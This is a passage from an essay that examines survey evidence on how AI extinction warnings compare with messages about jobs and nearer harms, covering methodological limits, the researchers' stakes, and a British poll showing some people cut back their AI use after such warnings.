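The score is relative, however. Every set has one best and one worst message, so the scores of all 18 messages average zero, and some must fall below zero even if all the messages are persuasive. Suppose a message about jobs would lead six more people in every hundred to write to their representative, and one about extinction would lead three more. The jobs message would rank higher, but it would also rank higher if it had no effect and the extinction message discouraged three in every hundred from writing. A campaigner would want to use both messages in the first case and neither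 in the second, but the ranking would be the same. Polling firms can partly fix this by asking after each set whether any of the four messages would make the person act.

Liking a message is also different from acting on it. Suppose most people find a message about extinction the least compelling of the four, but it moves one person in fifty to join a campaign. A message about jobs that many people like but nobody acts on would rank higher, even though a protest movement may depend on the few people who join because of the extinction message.

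The wording of individual messages also matters more than the number of showings suggests, because each theme had only three messages and one badly worded message can drag down the theme's average. In the mental health theme, a single message about an AI therapist pulled the average well below zero. Without it, the theme averaged about zero. Similarly, three messages about extinction can't represent every way of describing it. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible wordings.

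Their summary also slightly overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", when it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Those messages were also about mass death, which counts against fear of death as the reason extinction came last.

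The success of messages about jobs is easier to explain. Gallup found that 79% of Americans in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. A message that matches what people already expect will probably seem more compelling than one that requires them to believe something new.

Trippenbach and colleagues had a stake in the result. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. These organisations favour campaigning on nearer harms. The researchers argue for that approach before they report the test, then describe the test as validating their argument. They also wrote all the messages. None of this makes the result wrong, but an organisation that prefers blunt warnings should write its own and run the same test.

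They do not regard extinction as a distraction. They hope that anger about nearer harms will lead governments to require safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, and that these rules will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually combined into a single agenda. They admit that a campaign could instead achieve only an age limit for chatbots.

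### Belief, ranking and action

Warnings of extinction raised concern in every study but came last when people compared them with other messages. Both results can hold because the studies measured different things, and a warning can change someone's beliefs without changing their priorities or behaviour. For example, a man in Ohio might read about the book and raise his estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to 10%. If a pollster then showed him four messages about AI, he might still choose the one about jobs, because his own job is at risk this year. In November he might vote based on the price of food.

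A person's belief in a danger depends mostly on the arguments and on who makes them. A message's ranking depends on what it is compared with, so a warning about extinction might well outrank messages about slow chatbots. Whether people act depends on whether they can see something worth doing, which the book offers in more detail than Coxon's posts. A campaigner who wants a bill to pass therefore can't rely on evidence that a warning makes people more worried, but another message's higher score isn't enough reason to drop the warning.

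LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* suggests that the September warnings changed some people's behaviour, although SmarterArticles wrote that "nothing happened" after them. In an Opinium poll later that month, almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was about a third. Most of them had cut back rather than stopped.

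People reported their own behavior and reasons, and mentioning the warnings in the question encourages them to give the warnings as the reason. Even if only half of them had really cut back, the response would be large. Coxon had called for companies to coordinate and perhaps pause, but he hadn't asked the public to use less AI. Witte's model predicts that when a message gives readers no remedy they can carry out themselves, they fall back on what they already know, and anyone can avoid using a product on their own.

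Using a chatbot less does very little to prevent extinction, unless enough people do it to reduce what companies can spend on more powerful systems. In the same poll, 37% of British adults wanted to pause the most powerful AI until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18% wanted to stop its development altogether. A warning that also asked these people to write to their member of Parliament would have given them a way to support the policy they wanted.
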